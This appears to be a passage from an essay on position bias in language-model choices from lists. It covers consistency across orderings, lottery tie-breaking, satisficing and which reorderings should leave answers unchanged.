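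Making answers consistent across orders also doesn't fix errors that have other causes. In *Stance Drift*, where models had to recover a position from an argument, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over shuffled scales left GPT-4o-mini's score almost unchanged. The model's main difficulty was telling moderate positions from strong ones. With the usual order, it recovered "Agree strongly" 93% of the time but "Agree" only 11%.

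When there is an answer key, being right in every order is a better goal than just giving the same answer in every order. Consistency is still desirable without a key, but a developer who gets it by forcing answers to agree will probably lose disagreement between orders as a useful check.

### Equal candidates and lotteries

If Ana and Ben are equally good candidates, a judge that must pick the same winner in every order has to break the tie with something other than their order, perhaps a name or the typeface of a résumé. That is no better a reason than list order, and it may be worse, because shuffling the list would not give the losing candidate a chance to win.

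An alternative is a lottery. The argument for it is that two people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, since nothing else would treat them alike. The benefit grows when many employers use the same model. If ten employers each have to choose between Ana and Ben, a model that always picks Ana because of her typeface gives her all ten jobs. With ten separate coin tosses, the chance that Ben gets none is 1 in 1,024.

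Rubinstein and Salant show how order can break ties without disturbing the rest of a ranking. They consider rules with a property called partition independence. An employer with this property could split a list of applicants into two parts, choose the best from each, and then choose between those two, and would always end up with the same person as from the whole list. They prove that every such rule works in the following way:

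1. It ranks the items, with ties allowed.
2. It finds the items that share the highest rank.
3. It takes either the first or the last of them in the list, and always does the same for a given group of tied items.

Their example is an employer who grades every candidate and, if several tie for the top grade, hires whoever applied first or whoever was interviewed last.

The employer can easily turn this kind of order effect into a fair lottery by shuffling the list. If m candidates share the top grade, each then has a 1/m chance of being first among them.

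A model with a position bias may not follow such a rule. If being listed first outweighs a small difference in quality, shuffling gives a weaker candidate the same chance as a better one. The employer would then be running a lottery without knowing which candidates were in it. An open lottery is better in this respect because the employer decides in advance how close two scores must be to count as equal, publishes that margin, and has ordinary software make and record the draw.

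The open version also has drawbacks. A candidate who is slightly better may feel entitled to the job, and a random draw ignores that claim. The reply is that nobody knows who is better if the difference is smaller than the judge's own error. Any margin also creates a new boundary, and a candidate just outside it gets no chance. Finally, an applicant may prefer a poor reason for rejection to none, although a fair draw is at least an honest explanation.

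Breaking ties at random is compatible with order fairness. A random draw meets the equal-probability condition and conflicts only with the same-choice condition, so that condition should not be imposed on ties.

### Taking the first acceptable option

Survey respondents who settle for a satisfactory answer are following a version of what economists call satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is. This can be sensible when looking at each option takes time or money.

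Suppose somebody is looking for a flat. Quality varies evenly between 0 and 1, there are plenty of flats, and each viewing costs c on the same scale. If the best flat so far has quality t, one more viewing improves on it by (1 − t)²/2 on average. It pays to stop when that gain is no larger than the cost, so the lowest acceptable quality is

t = 1 − √(2c)

With a cost of 0.02, the person should take the first flat with a quality of at least 0.8, which takes five viewings on average. As the cost falls to zero, the standard rises to 1, and the person no longer has a reason to settle for a flat that is only good enough.

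A model choosing from a list in its prompt saves little work by stopping at an early option. It processes the entire prompt before it begins its answer, so if it chooses the third of 20 options, it has still read the other 17. It could save work only if it writes out its reasoning about each option in turn. A shopping agent that has to open a web page for every product does extra work for each one it considers, and a user might reasonably want it to stop early.

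Some models behave like satisficers anyway. In Rubinstein and Salant's account, a satisficer takes the first of two acceptable options and the last of two unacceptable ones, which is the pattern Yin and colleagues found with pairs of résumés and colours. But the account can't explain why GPT-4o-mini took the middle of three near-white colours, because a satisficer would take the first if all three were acceptable and the last if none was.

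A tester could look for satisficing more directly by reshuffling only the options after the one where the model supposedly stopped. If a chooser stops at the third option, the order of the later ones can't affect its choice, so a model whose answer changes isn't satisficing.

Another possibility is that the chooser considers only part of the list. In *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ulku, 2020), the chooser goes down the list to a random depth and then picks from the options seen. Small models' strong preference for the top of very long lists looks similar, but a preference for the last option does not, because the chooser is least likely to reach that option.

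Even where stopping early makes sense, it benefits whoever is choosing, while an option near the end of the list may never be considered. Shuffling the list for each user would spread that disadvantage among the sellers or applicants. Putting the most promising options first would serve the user better, but would give whoever sorts the list much of the power to decide who wins.

### Which reorderings should make no difference?

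These objections leave a narrower demand than invariance to every possible reordering. A model's answer, or its odds of giving each answer, should stay the same when a reordering changes nothing relevant to the question. What that allows depends on the list:

| List | What a tester can reorder | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Four metals in a quiz | All 24 orders | Same answer |
| Options including "none of the above" | All orders, after rewording it as "none of these" | Same answer |
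| Images in a question about "the second image" | Any order | The answer follows the new second image |
| Search results with no written rank | Only results that the search program considers equal | Same answer |
| Search results with their ranks beside them | All orders, as long as each rank stays with its result | Same answer |
| Two equally good applicants | Both orders | Same odds, though the winner may differ |

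Somebody has to decide which row applies, and a model's confidence is a poor basis for that decision. For an exam, whoever wrote the questions is best placed to mark those in which order matters. For search results, the company that runs the search program is best placed to decide, since it knows how it sorted them. An employer has to decide whether the order of applications counts, and if early applicants have priority, the employer should state this in the job advertisement.

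These people may have their own interests. An online shop that sells the top places on its page could claim that its order reflects relevance, and a developer could exclude difficult questions from a test by claiming that their order has meaning. Publishing the excluded questions would let others check the developer's claim. For systems already in use, Paruchuri and colleagues suggest recording the input order as a system setting. A rejected applicant or seller could then at least find out their position in the list and ask for the same decision with the list in another order.
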